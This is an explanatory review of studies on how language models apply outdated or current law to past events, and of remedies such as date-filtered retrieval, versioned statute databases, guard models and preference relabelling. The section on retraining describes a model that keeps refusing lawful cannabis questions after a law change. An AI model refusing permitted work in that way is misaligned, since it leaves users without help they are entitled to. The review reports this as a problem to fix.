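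Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on amendments made after November 1, 2024. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which both had earlier training cutoffs, answered them in four settings. In the first, the model had only its own weights, and in the second, it could search the web. The other two used date-filtered retrieval, in which software reads the date of the facts from the question and supplies only provisions in force on that date. The software picked provisions by similarity to the question in one of these settings, and the model picked them from the statute's table of contents in the other.

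Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version it applied. The table shows the share of answers with a perfect score:

| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Provisions | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 alone | 40% | 0% | 3% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 with web search | 47% | 3% | 3% | 17% |
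| ChatGPT-5.1 with date-filtered retrieval | 83% | 46–50% | 47–48% | 73–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone | 24% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with web search | 63% | 17% | 19% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with date-filtered retrieval | 83–87% | 50–51% | 48–50% | 70–71% |

The 40% for ChatGPT-5.1 alone overstates how well it applied the law. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether M's objection was valid, so random guessing would get about half of those right. A model that always applied the old rule would do worse than guessing, because the reviewers kept only questions on which the two versions lead to different results. ChatGPT-5.1 therefore reached some correct outcomes for the wrong reasons. Its reasoning never earned a perfect score and averaged about 0.2 with partial credit.

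The models were instructed to say when they lacked the information to answer. ChatGPT-5.1 never did, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions. These refusals probably explain part of Claude's lower outcome score, but a refusal is better for a landlord than a wrong answer stated confidently.

Web search helped Claude much more than ChatGPT. Both models could choose whether to search, and a model with no indication that a law has been amended has little reason to look for an amendment. Date-filtered retrieval removes that choice. Accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of the questions, so the filter contributed much of the gain. Even when given the right version of the law, the models earned perfect marks for reasoning only about half the time.

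A model graded the answers in the study, so a legal expert independently scored 192 of them. The expert and the model agreed closely on outcomes, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.55 for the provisions cited, so the outcome scores are more reliable than the provision scores.

### New rules applied to old facts

The other 197 German questions describe events between March 2005 and June 2024 to which an earlier version of the law applies. Of these, 113 depend on one provision, like the case of the motorist's blood sample. The other 84 depend on several, at least one of them in an older version. In one of these, an auditor negligently misses irregularities in a company's accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. At the time, the Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5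 million for companies of this kind, so a model that applies current law awards the full €1.2 million.

Prior and colleagues gave these questions to newer models, with these shares of fully correct outcomes:

| Model | Provisions needed | Alone | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several | 43% | 39% | 57–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
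| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 26% | 64% | 74–79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Several | 27% | 30% | 39–45% |

With web search, average outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 lower for events before October 30, 2014 than for later ones. The other settings showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues suggest that search tools favor recent pages and so return the current wording. They cite an experiment in which language models ranked passages higher after researchers added later publication dates without changing the text. The rarity of pages with the 2006 wording may also contribute.

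Prior and colleagues say they have mixed evidence of a recency bias in the models themselves, because the gap appeared only with web search. The evidence from China is much stronger. On January 1, 2021, the Chinese Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. Courts still apply the old statutes to many earlier events, such as a guarantee given in 2016.

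Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half of them apply the old statutes and half the Code. The model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply. Its score is:

```
provisions that the model and the court both cite in the same version
---------------------------------------------------------------------
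          provisions that the model or the court cites
```

If the court cites two articles of the old Contract Law, a model that cites one of them and the Code article that replaced the other scores 0.5.

Nine models took the test on random samples of 100 cases of each kind, repeated four times. They were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, three sizes of Qwen3, and LegalOne-8B, a small model specialized in Chinese law. They scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on Code cases, but scores on cases under the old statutes ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Code where an earlier statute governed, and at most 14% were the opposite mistake.

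The same imbalance appears in Korean law, even when the question describes the change. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) includes 100 multiple-choice questions about real cases. For each one, the model reads a summary of a judgment and an explanation of how the law changed, then chooses when the act and the trial must have taken place for a court to reach the same result. Guessing among the four options gets 25% right.

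At its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 60% of questions correctly when the new rule governed and 5% when the old one did. A score that far below chance means it systematically chose the new rule. Raising the reasoning setting one step increased the scores to 75% and 43%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 82% and 72%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got none of the old-rule questions right. But only eight of the 100 questions are about amendments. The rest are about changed precedents and about statutes invalidated on constitutional grounds.

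*NitiBench+* examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that half cite law that has since changed. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the provision did not list siblings. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that applied the current text to this case would reach the opposite result.

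To measure the effect of such mistakes, the study gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) either the current text or the text in force at the time. A panel of three other models graded the answers by the ten-point standard of the Thai bar examination. Answers based on the current text scored an average of 0.25 points lower where the legislature had amended the law and 0.79 points lower where it had repealed it. These differences are modest partly because the verdict is often the same under both texts. Using the text in force at the time raised the models' rate of agreement with the court by 1.6 percentage points on amended law and 4.5 percentage points on repealed law, but it mainly improved their reasoning.

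Stronger models' scores generally fell more when they were given the wrong text, by up to 1.35 points on repealed law. *NitiBench+* attributes this to the way these models base their answers on the text they receive. If so, a better model will not make up for an outdated database, and may follow it more closely.

### Where the reasoning breaks

Huang and colleagues tested whether recency bias arises because models never learned the old law well. In each of 50 questions, they quoted a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute. For example, the old Succession Law let a person's grandchildren inherit in place of a child who had died first. The Code extends this to the children of a brother or sister who had died first. The models answered 88% to 100% of these questions correctly. They also got more than 80% right on 16 questions about which law governs under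 stated conditions.

The models therefore had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. However, a model asked about versions of a law is also being told that more than one exists, which doesn't happen in a real case. Huang and colleagues added a similar reminder to the original task, telling models to consider the timing of events and whether the law is retroactive, but not which law to choose. On old-statute cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from at most 0.15 to about 0.5, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting rose from 0.24 to 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to about 0.1.

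More reasoning did not reliably raise scores as the reminder did. Without the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.03 at every reasoning setting, while a version of the smallest Qwen3 model that answers without extended reasoning scored 0.29, the highest of any configuration among the nine models. Success on this task had little to do with scores on general tests of science and programming, but with the reminder, models that did well on those tests tended to do better here too.

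Huang and colleagues also looked at how certain four of the models were when reasoning about versions of the law. After a reminder, the models were less certain and more often right. This is consistent with them normally settling on the newer law too quickly, but doesn't prove it. Adding a line about dates to the agent's instructions is an easy improvement for a developer, but these scores are too low for it to be the only safeguard.

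Recognizing a version is also easier than recalling it. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, asked eight models 3,800 questions about time in Chinese law, divided into nine tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 100:

| Task | Questions | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the date a version took effect | 485 | 88 | 6 |
| Name the version in force on a given date | 452 | 61 | 4 |
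| Say whether a version was in force on a given date | 480 | 93 | 45 |
| Say how two events in a case relate in time | 450 | 93 | 17 |
| Count the days between two events | 550 | 99 | 23 |
| Put four events in order | 500 | 98 | 45 |
| Find the events closest to or between given events | 594 | 89 | 34 |
| Decide whether a legal right has expired | 180 | 77 | 40 |
| Decide whether the time limit for suing has passed | 109 | 83 | 8 |

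Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on scored highest overall, at 84.6, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 28.1. The other models tested were GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B, LegalOne-8B and DISC-LawLLM-7B. The leading models could count days and order events almost perfectly. Their weakest task was naming the version of the law in force, where the best model got 61% right.

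In 85% of the errors on that task, the model named the right statute but got its version label (such as the year of the amendment) wrong. GPT-5.4 mostly left the label out, while LegalOne-8B mostly invented one for a statute that needed none. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 omitted fewer labels but invented more, while LegalOne-8B invented fewer but omitted more.

Some of the errors reported in *LexKairos* were unfinished answers. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned about whether a right had expired, 23% of its answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. It got 74% of the completed answers right, but only 57% of all its answers. Step-by-step instructions written with legal experts made its answers on this task about 70% shorter, with comparable accuracy.

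Models also fail to notice when the text they receive lacks a provision they need. For a second set of 279 questions, Jung and colleagues supplied all, some or none of the provisions needed to answer a legal query, and asked the model whether it needed another. At the low reasoning setting, GPT-5 got 97% right when the text was complete but 65% when part of it was missing. With less reasoning, it got 72% of the incomplete cases right. Jung and colleagues suspect that models fill the gap from memory. The questions come from only 22 consultations, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an agent that receives an amended provision without its transitional rule could make the same mistake.

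### Changes made by courts

An agent has to learn from the judgment itself that a precedent has been overruled. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier case. The models received the full later opinion, typically about 17,600 words long.

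Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the case or cases that an opinion overruled 73% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 71% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33%, the large Qwen3 model 2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite less than 1%. Some answers were incomplete. For example, one answer named only one of the two precedents that *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled, so an agent relying on it would have treated the other as good law. Other answers named a case that the opinion only mentions or that does not appear in it.

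The models did not do consistently better when the question named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 got 75% right but wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42% right and answered "unknown" 131 times. When the question reversed the order, both models always answered correctly that the earlier case could not have overruled the later one. Yet on the open question, one answer listed a 1914 decision as overruling a 1925 case.

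Accuracy was lower for older opinions. GPT-5 identified the overruled cases 82% of the time for decisions since 1954, but only 35% of the time for the 17 decisions before 1882. Prior and colleagues describe this study as a test of recency bias, but the models tested did not have to choose between an old and a new rule. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the study, suggest that models have trouble with the language and citation style of older opinions.

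In a third set of Korean questions, models had to identify why courts had begun to decide an issue differently. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, recognized 90% of the changes that came from the text of the law but only 45% of those that came from a reversed precedent. All of these tests leave out gradual change, in which courts narrow a precedent over the years without overruling it. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) provides a larger test, with 6,294 claims in everyday language that a model has to label as supported, refuted or overruled.

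### Results for current models

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments. Huang and colleagues repeated their main test with some of the successors. The table compares models at the same reasoning setting:

| Model | Cases under the old statutes | Cases under the Civil Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
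| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The newer models are clearly better on old law, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.41 with medium reasoning. But every configuration of them still did better on Code cases. Claude Opus 5.5 also lost some accuracy on Code cases, so part of its gain on old law may come from choosing old law more often overall.

In November 2026, *NitiBench+* ranked 33 models, including several of the strongest public ones, on 500 unpublished questions. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 7.78 out of ten when it could search Thai law, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 7.68. From memory alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40, and all 6,157 sections it cited were real. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7.28 with search and 6.90 without. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39 with search but 3.79 from memory.

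These results are good by the standard of the Thai bar examination, and about seven in ten questions in the full benchmark involve law that has since changed. But they do not show that recency bias has disappeared. Every question states the date of the decision, and the search tool returns only the law in force on that date, so with search the model never has to choose which version of the law to apply. Drug law was among the three hardest of the 17 subjects, and 69 of its 74 cases in the full benchmark involve law that has since been repealed.

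The most direct measurements of staleness in these studies are still those of ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. A newer model's training data may well include the 2025 tenancy rule, but not an amendment adopted after its cutoff. Prior and colleagues cite research in which newer, more capable models often lost accuracy faster on later events.

### From answering questions to acting

Most of the German questions are simpler than a real case. A model wrote them, and each contains a date that basic software can find. V's agent would instead have a file with the dates of the lease, the notice, M's email and perhaps a court hearing. It would have to know that the email's date determines which form M needed, because a date filter given the wrong date could return the wrong version of the law. The Chinese test is closer to a real case because it uses real disputes and leaves the model to work out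 which event matters. This may be one reason its scores for old law are so much lower.

Real statutes also change more often than most of these tests suggest. The Chinese study compares the law before and after one large reform, but *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) collected 21,040 versions of 3,696 articles of the French tax code, an average of almost six per article. The article on tax-exempt income has 94 versions.

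Few legal benchmarks grade a model on which version of a law it uses. *NitiBench+* reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and concluded that none does. That is slightly overstated, since the German and Chinese studies both do so, but most published scores for legal AI don't measure either error.

None of the experiments let a model act on its answer. Unlike the models in these tests, an agent can check the gazette, run a rule program or ask a lawyer, but its mistakes can also do more harm. Searching can also introduce errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. A more realistic test would give an agent V's whole file, change the law partway through the tenancy and check which letters it sends.

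## Supplying the law in force while the agent works

In the German tests, models did best when software chose the version of the law and handed it to them. An agent working on a real file gets no such help unless a developer builds it in. To answer M's email, V's agent, or the software around it, has to go through six steps:

1. Fix the jurisdiction. M's flat is in Germany, so German tenancy law applies.
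2. Identify the legally decisive event and its date. For the form of the objection, this is M's email of February 20, 2025.
3. Select the versions valid on that date. This rules out the wording of section 574b that ended on December 31, 2024.
4. Retrieve the relevant provisions. Besides section 574b, the agent needs the definition of text form in section 126b and any transitional rule.
5. Apply them. The email is legible, names M and can be stored, so it has the required form.
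6. Record which version the agent used and when it looked the version up.

### What goes wrong at each step

A German-language web search for a tenant's objection can return Austrian and Swiss pages, which describe different law. Some duties also come from two legal systems at once. De Martim gives the example of EU directives, which member states turn into national law, so an agent may need dated versions of both the directive and the national law.

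The decisive date is harder to find because V's file contains several dates. Suppose V had given notice on December 20, 2024 and M had objected by email on January 10, 2025. An agent that looked up the law on the date of the notice would wrongly conclude that M needed a signed letter. Yet the date of the notice does determine which rules the notice itself had to meet. The agent therefore needs to determine the relevant date separately for each legal question.

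Searching with an imprecise date can return the wrong version of a law. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, built a search tool for Chinese statutes that expands a bare year to January 1 through December 31. A similar search for "2017" in the case of the German motorist's blood sample would return both versions of section 81a, because the rule changed that August.

Retrieval can also find the right version of a law but return too little of its text. Article 150 of Brazil's constitution bars the state from taxing certain groups. De Martim points out that one of its sub-items consists only of a phrase naming religious bodies and their charities. The ban on taxing them is in the lines above, so a search that returns only the sub-item, as the best match, leaves out the ban.

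An agent might also never start the procedure, since nothing in M's email suggests that the law has changed. Fan and colleagues warn their agent that its legal knowledge may be outdated and instruct it not to use anything it has not looked up. A model can fail to follow an instruction, so it is safer for the surrounding software to require a lookup before the agent can send a rejection letter.

### Why similarity cannot establish validity

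Most retrieval systems choose texts by similarity. They turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. De Martim argues that similarity cannot establish which law was valid. Validity depends on official acts, such as the amendment that replaced one wording with another, and a passage's similarity to the question contains no information about those acts. Successive versions of a provision also share most of their words, so their embeddings are nearly the same.

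The search tool built by Fan and colleagues illustrates the point. It ranks articles in three ways: by exact keywords, by embeddings, and by BM25, a standard formula for matching words. It then combines the ranks:

```
score = 3 / (60 + keyword rank)
      + 2 / (60 + embedding rank)
      + 1 / (60 + BM25 rank)
```

If the old version of section 574b came first in all three rankings and the new one second, they would score 0.098 and 0.097. The formula does not include dates, so a version's score does not depend on whether it was valid in the period in question. The tool discards articles that were not valid in that period before it ranks the rest.

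A date filter therefore solves much of the problem, provided the dates are right. De Martim also wants the system to return the surrounding provisions that give a fragment its meaning, and to name the act that put the wording into force. If the system has no version for a date, it should report that instead of offering the nearest one. Common quality tests for retrieval would miss the use of a wrong version, because they check whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text, and an answer that faithfully applies the old section 574b to M's email would pass.

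### A fixed set of database operations

De Martim's remedy is to let the model call a fixed set of operations on a versioned database. *Deterministic Legal Agents* specifies them. For M's case, the main calls would look roughly like this:

```
resolveItemReference("section 574b of the Civil Code")
    → a ranked list of candidates, from which the agent picks one

getValidVersions(section 574b,
                 at = February 20, 2025,
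                 observerTime = today)
    → the version in force since January 1, 2025

getItemAncestors(section 574b)
    → the parts of the code that contain it

getVersionTextUnits(that version)
    → its wording
```

Here `at` is the validity date and `observerTime` is the record date, so the second call is the version query V(p, t, u). A related operation, `getApplicableVersions`, uses the date of application instead. In November 2024, before the new wording applied, it would have returned the right rule on transfer-price records.

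Only the first call involves guesswork, because a phrase like "Article 6" can refer to many provisions. The other calls always return the same result for the same inputs and data. The language model plans the calls and writes the answer, but it cannot write its own database queries, because a query that omits the date filter can run without an error and return repealed wording unnoticed.

The agent can still make errors. Both dates default to the current time, so an agent that forgets to give a validity date gets today's law, which repeats the recency error. Requiring the date would be a simple improvement. The agent can also pick the wrong statute or never ask for a related provision. The log of calls lets a reviewer find such mistakes afterwards but doesn't prevent them. If a statute's text and a court's binding interpretation are both stored as valid versions, the operation returns both,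 and the agent has to choose between them.

There is little evidence for the design. De Martim's survey includes no benchmark comparison of existing systems, and *Deterministic Legal Agents* is a specification with worked examples. The argument against relying on similarity alone is convincing without an experiment, but nobody has shown that the full design produces more correct answers than ordinary search with a good date filter. The design also costs much more, because legal experts have to build and maintain the database.

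### The case for looser search

A capable agent that searches freely can find court decisions, official guidance and commentary that nobody has entered in a curated database, and can discover that the law has changed. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a Chinese couple made three conflicting wills: one handwritten in 2001, one notarized in 2002 and one recorded on audio in 2004, the year they both died. Under the Inheritance Law of that time, an audio recording could not override a notarized will, but under the Civil Code, in force since 2021, the latest will prevails.

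The agent's first web search contained no date but returned articles explaining that the rule had changed. The agent then searched the statute collection for 2004 and correctly applied the old law. Fan and colleagues credit the date filter with keeping out the Civil Code. However, the search results they print include a Civil Code article marked as effective from 2021. The web articles may therefore have helped the agent choose the right law more than the filter did.

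Recent tax results also give some support to free search. In tests by Han and colleagues, web search without a curated database raised the share of returns that GPT-6 got completely right from 38% to 66%. The share rose from 40% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only from 40% to 48% for Claude Fable 5.1. The models also had to do long calculations, so better search would not have fixed all of the remaining errors.

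De Martim accepts ordinary search for exploratory research and informal advice, and intends the stricter design for uses that can tolerate a refusal but not an unnoticed error. An agent that can reject a tenant's objection is one such use. It could still search freely for what might matter, then confirm the wording and dates with fixed operations before acting. Even an agent that was much better at searching would need this second source wherever past versions of the law are hard to find on the web.

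### Training agents to put dates in their searches

Fan and colleagues trained a search agent to take dates into account. They started with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and gave it web search, a tool for reading web pages, and their collection of all historical versions of 16 Chinese statutes. The training set had 3,584 questions in seven tasks, and 2,104 of the questions mentioned a specific year. In one task, which they created, the agent must give the exact text of an article as it stood at a given time, such as March 2004.

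The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes its more successful behavior more likely. The agent made eight attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. The software then compared each attempt with the other seven:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
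```

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Fan and colleagues also strengthened this signal wherever the model had been very uncertain what to write next, because they expected it to be uncertain about whether to include a date in a query. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on whether the agent included a date.

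Over 112 training steps, the number of the agent's queries with an explicit date rose from about 100 to more than 250. The two final test sets had 527 and 571 questions that included a year, and the agent wrote 502 and 537 dated queries on them. The comparison search agents wrote between 97 and 227.

The table shows the scores on the seven tasks, out of 100. The last column is calculated from the published results:

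| System | All seven tasks | Reciting the statute | Other six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 55.9 | 96.7 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 50.6 | 63.3 | 48.4 |
| LegalDelta, a Chinese legal model, from memory | 48.7 | 52.3 | 48.1 |
| DeepPlanner, a search agent using the web | 39.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B before training, from memory | 33.9 | 36.4 | 33.5 |

The agent's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, comes almost entirely from reciting statutes. The agent could look up the text in a collection of statutes labeled by date, while DeepSeek had to reproduce it without looking it up. The comparison with DeepPlanner is fairer because both started from the same model and trained on the same questions. The agent was well ahead of DeepPlanner on the other tasks too. But DeepPlanner had no statute collection, so the gap does not measure the effect of training alone.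 Fan and colleagues also trained a version of their agent without the collection, and its average reward at the end of training was 0.47 instead of 0.56.

The agent scored 63.7 on six professional exams not used in its training, compared with 53.9 for DeepPlanner and 66.4 for DeepSeek. A small model can evidently learn to request the law of the right year when the question states the year. These results provide little evidence of how the agent would handle a file like V's, in which it first has to work out which date matters.

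### Letting a program apply the rule

As the German study showed, models often reason badly even with the right version of the law. One response is to have the model extract the facts from the file and let an executable statute compute the result. In M's case, the model would record that the tenant objected by email on February 20, 2025, and the program would return "valid".

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested this arrangement on a standard set of US tax cases. In one setting, models received the statutes as text and answered directly. In the other, they translated each case into facts in Prolog, and a program that experts had written from the statutes worked out the answer. Some questions ask for the tax owed, while others ask whether a statement about the case is true. The table shows the share of correct answers:

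| Model | Tax owed: direct | Tax owed: with program | True or false: direct | True or false: with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 88% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% | 95% | 87% |

The program greatly improved weak models' calculations and modestly improved those of stronger models. GPT-5.1 gained one percentage point. All 12 models did worse with the program on true-or-false questions that need no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent.

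One reason is probably that errors now occur when the model translates the facts for the program. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* explains that an expert's program expects certain facts in one particular form, although other forms would be just as reasonable. A model can understand the case and still write a fact that the program does not recognize.

The translation can also conceal a legal judgment. Suppose M had signed a letter on December 20, 2024, scanned it and emailed the scan. A model might record this as a signed letter, and the program would then accept it. Under the old rule V needed the paper original, so the answer would be wrong even though the program was correct. A correct program also gives a wrong answer if the model extracts the wrong date.

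Some errors become refusals, which is often an improvement. In the earlier tax study, whose results Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 calculated 76% of the amounts correctly and 24% incorrectly when it answered directly. With the experts' program and a check on its output, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and gave no answer for the other 48%. That suits an agent that can pass unanswered cases to people, but they would have to handle about half the caseload.

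A mistake in the program affects every case that reaches it. Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a program for 2024 tax returns, and it calculated 91.4% of the individual entries correctly. But only 35.3% of the returns were completely right, because the program got the refund line wrong on every return with a refund. Such a mistake is more damaging than a model's occasional slip, but it is easier to find, and one correction fixes all the affected returns.

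### Safety policies read at run time

Developers of safety systems face a similar problem when their rules change. Many use a guard model, a separate model that checks what a chatbot writes or what an agent is about to do. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes the policy of traditional guard models as fixed at training or evaluation. In the system it presents, each request can set which categories of harm to check for, such as violence or data leakage, and how sensitive the check should be.

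OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as part of its input. *SafePyramid* (2026) and *CourtGuard* (2026) test it with the policy in the developer message and the conversation to be judged in the user message. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

V's property manager could use such a model to check outgoing letters. The policy might include the sentence "Block any letter that rejects a tenant's objection for lack of a signature if the tenant objected in text form on or after January 1, 2025." The manager could add this sentence on the day of the change. It needs the date because the signature rule still applies to earlier objections. Because the sentence summarizes the law, someone also has to link it to section 574b and update it when that section changes again.

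A guard model may not apply a new policy it is given. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard receives the policy as context but keeps its own fixed categories of harm. A rule on tenancy objections might not fit any of those categories.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) organizes policies as an editable tree and traces which policy is used in each decision. A legal agent should similarly record which version of the law it used. Jev-Guard classified 93.7% of 7,033 test cases correctly, taking an average of 58 milliseconds each. When it controlled what an agent was allowed to do, it was faster than a language model acting as judge, but the agent completed fewer of its normal tasks. If a guard wrongly blocks V's letters, some could miss their deadlines.

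### When memory contradicts the supplied text

All these methods assume that the model follows the text it receives, even if it learned a different rule in training. In a relevant experiment, Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed numbers in the tax rules, in both the text and the program, but left the cases unchanged. On true-or-false questions that involve calculation, the accuracy of GPT-5's direct answers fell from 98% to 85%. When the program applied the rules, accuracy stayed at 95%.

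This may have happened because the models remembered the test, although it looks like a model relying on the rules it remembers. GPT-5 also fell to 85% when the researchers changed only the figures in the cases and kept the original rules, so remembering the real tax law would have done no harm. Given several near-identical versions of a test case, Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out the original, scoring at least 90% after correction for guessing. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which recognized far fewer of the originals, did no worse under the changed rules than under the real ones.

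In the Thai study, by contrast, outdated text generally hurt stronger models more, which suggests that they followed the supplied text over what they remembered. It is still unclear how often models rely on memory instead, and this probably varies with the model and with how familiar the old rule is.

Developers can test their own agent by giving it M's email of February 20, 2025 twice, first with the new wording of section 574b and then with the old, each time presented as the text in force. The answer should change from valid to invalid. If it stays the same, the agent is not using the text it receives, and its record of the version it retrieved does not show what the answer was based on.

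## Retraining and editing models after a rule changes

Giving V's agent the current text of section 574b doesn't change its weights. A model's weights store information about the law, but they also determine behavior learned in training, such as which requests it refuses and what it treats as permitted. If a country legalizes growing a few cannabis plants at home, a model trained to refuse questions about growing cannabis may keep refusing even with the new statute in its input, because its training never made the refusal depend on the law.

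The AI Act now bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. A developer that lets anyone download its image model can't rely on a written instruction against such images, because users can delete it. A refusal trained into the weights is harder to remove, though users can still do so by training the model further.

### Sorting old training examples under a new policy

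Developers teach a model much of this behavior with preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, with a label for the better one. The labels follow the developer's policy at the time, so some become wrong when the policy changes. Paying people to relabel everything is slow and expensive.

TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation), which Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) present in *The Realignment Problem*, reuses the old pairs. A stronger model judges both responses under the new policy, and the result determines what happens to the pair:

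| Old winner | Old loser | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the new policy | Complies | Invert: train the model to prefer the old loser |
| Violates the new policy | Violates it too | Punish: make both responses less likely |
| Complies | Complies or violates | Retain: keep the model's behavior as it is |

The experiments used developers' rules, not statutes, but the tenancy amendment shows how the sorting could work for law. A landlord asks whether a tenant's emailed objection of February 2025 is valid. The old winner is "no, because the signature is missing" and the old loser is "yes", so TRACE inverts the pair. If the old loser is instead "no, the tenant must send a notarized letter", both responses are wrong and TRACE penalizes both. If the email dates from December 2024, the old winner is still right and TRACE keeps the pair. If the prompt gives no date, it has no single correct label.

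Sen Sharma and colleagues' method can fail when a new rule permits something that was previously banned. In the cannabis example, the response preferred under the old policy is a refusal, and the rejected one is a helpful answer. If the new policy only permits the model to help, both responses comply. The method puts such pairs in the "retain" group, so training would keep the model refusing. To prevent this, the developer has to state in the policy that refusing a lawful request is a violation.

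### What the training does

For each response y, the software compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. In simplified notation, the training minimizes these losses:

```
s(y)    =  log( probability of y now / probability of y originally )

Invert  =  −log σ( β · [ s(loser) − s(winner) ] )
Punish  =  −log σ( −β · s(winner) )  −  log σ( −β · s(loser) )
Retain  =  KL( original model ‖ model in training )

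Total   =  sum of w · loss over the inverted and punished pairs
           +  α · sum of the retain losses
```

The score s(y) is zero at the start and rises as the response becomes more likely. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts. With β = 1, an inverted pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the old loser and halves that of the old winner, the loss falls to 0.22.

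The punish loss only teaches the model what not to say, so TRACE can have another model write a compliant response and train the first model to prefer it to the response preferred before the rule changed. The retain loss penalizes the model for drifting from its old behavior on examples where that behavior is still right. It measures drift using KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and α sets the size of the penalty.

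Each conflict gets a weight, w, so that training focuses on the most useful ones. The software first works out which change to the model's parameters would best improve compliance on a mixed batch of sorted pairs. It then does the same for each single conflict. A conflict gets a large w if the two changes point in the same direction, and a w of zero if they point in opposite directions. The mixed batch comes from the same sorting as the labels, so a mistake by the judge affects both the labels and w.

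### How well TRACE worked

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested two policy changes, both using PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with 19 categories of harm. In the first, the new policy ranked the categories by severity and added exceptions, such as one for clearly educational material on digital crime. The second used 30,000 prompts from the dataset and only four categories. The rules on financial crime and intellectual property stayed the same, harsh criticism became acceptable when a user asks for it, and the model now had to refuse to discuss alternative medicine.

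People who compared responses under the new policy preferred TRACE to U2A, a method that only suppresses bad responses, in 81.8% of cases on the first change and 85.3% on the second. The first figure is a win rate, although the project page describes it as the share of a gap that TRACE closed. Models retrained on a complete set of new labels beat TRACE in 68.2% and 74.6% of comparisons, according to the 2025 preprint by Sen Sharma and colleagues.

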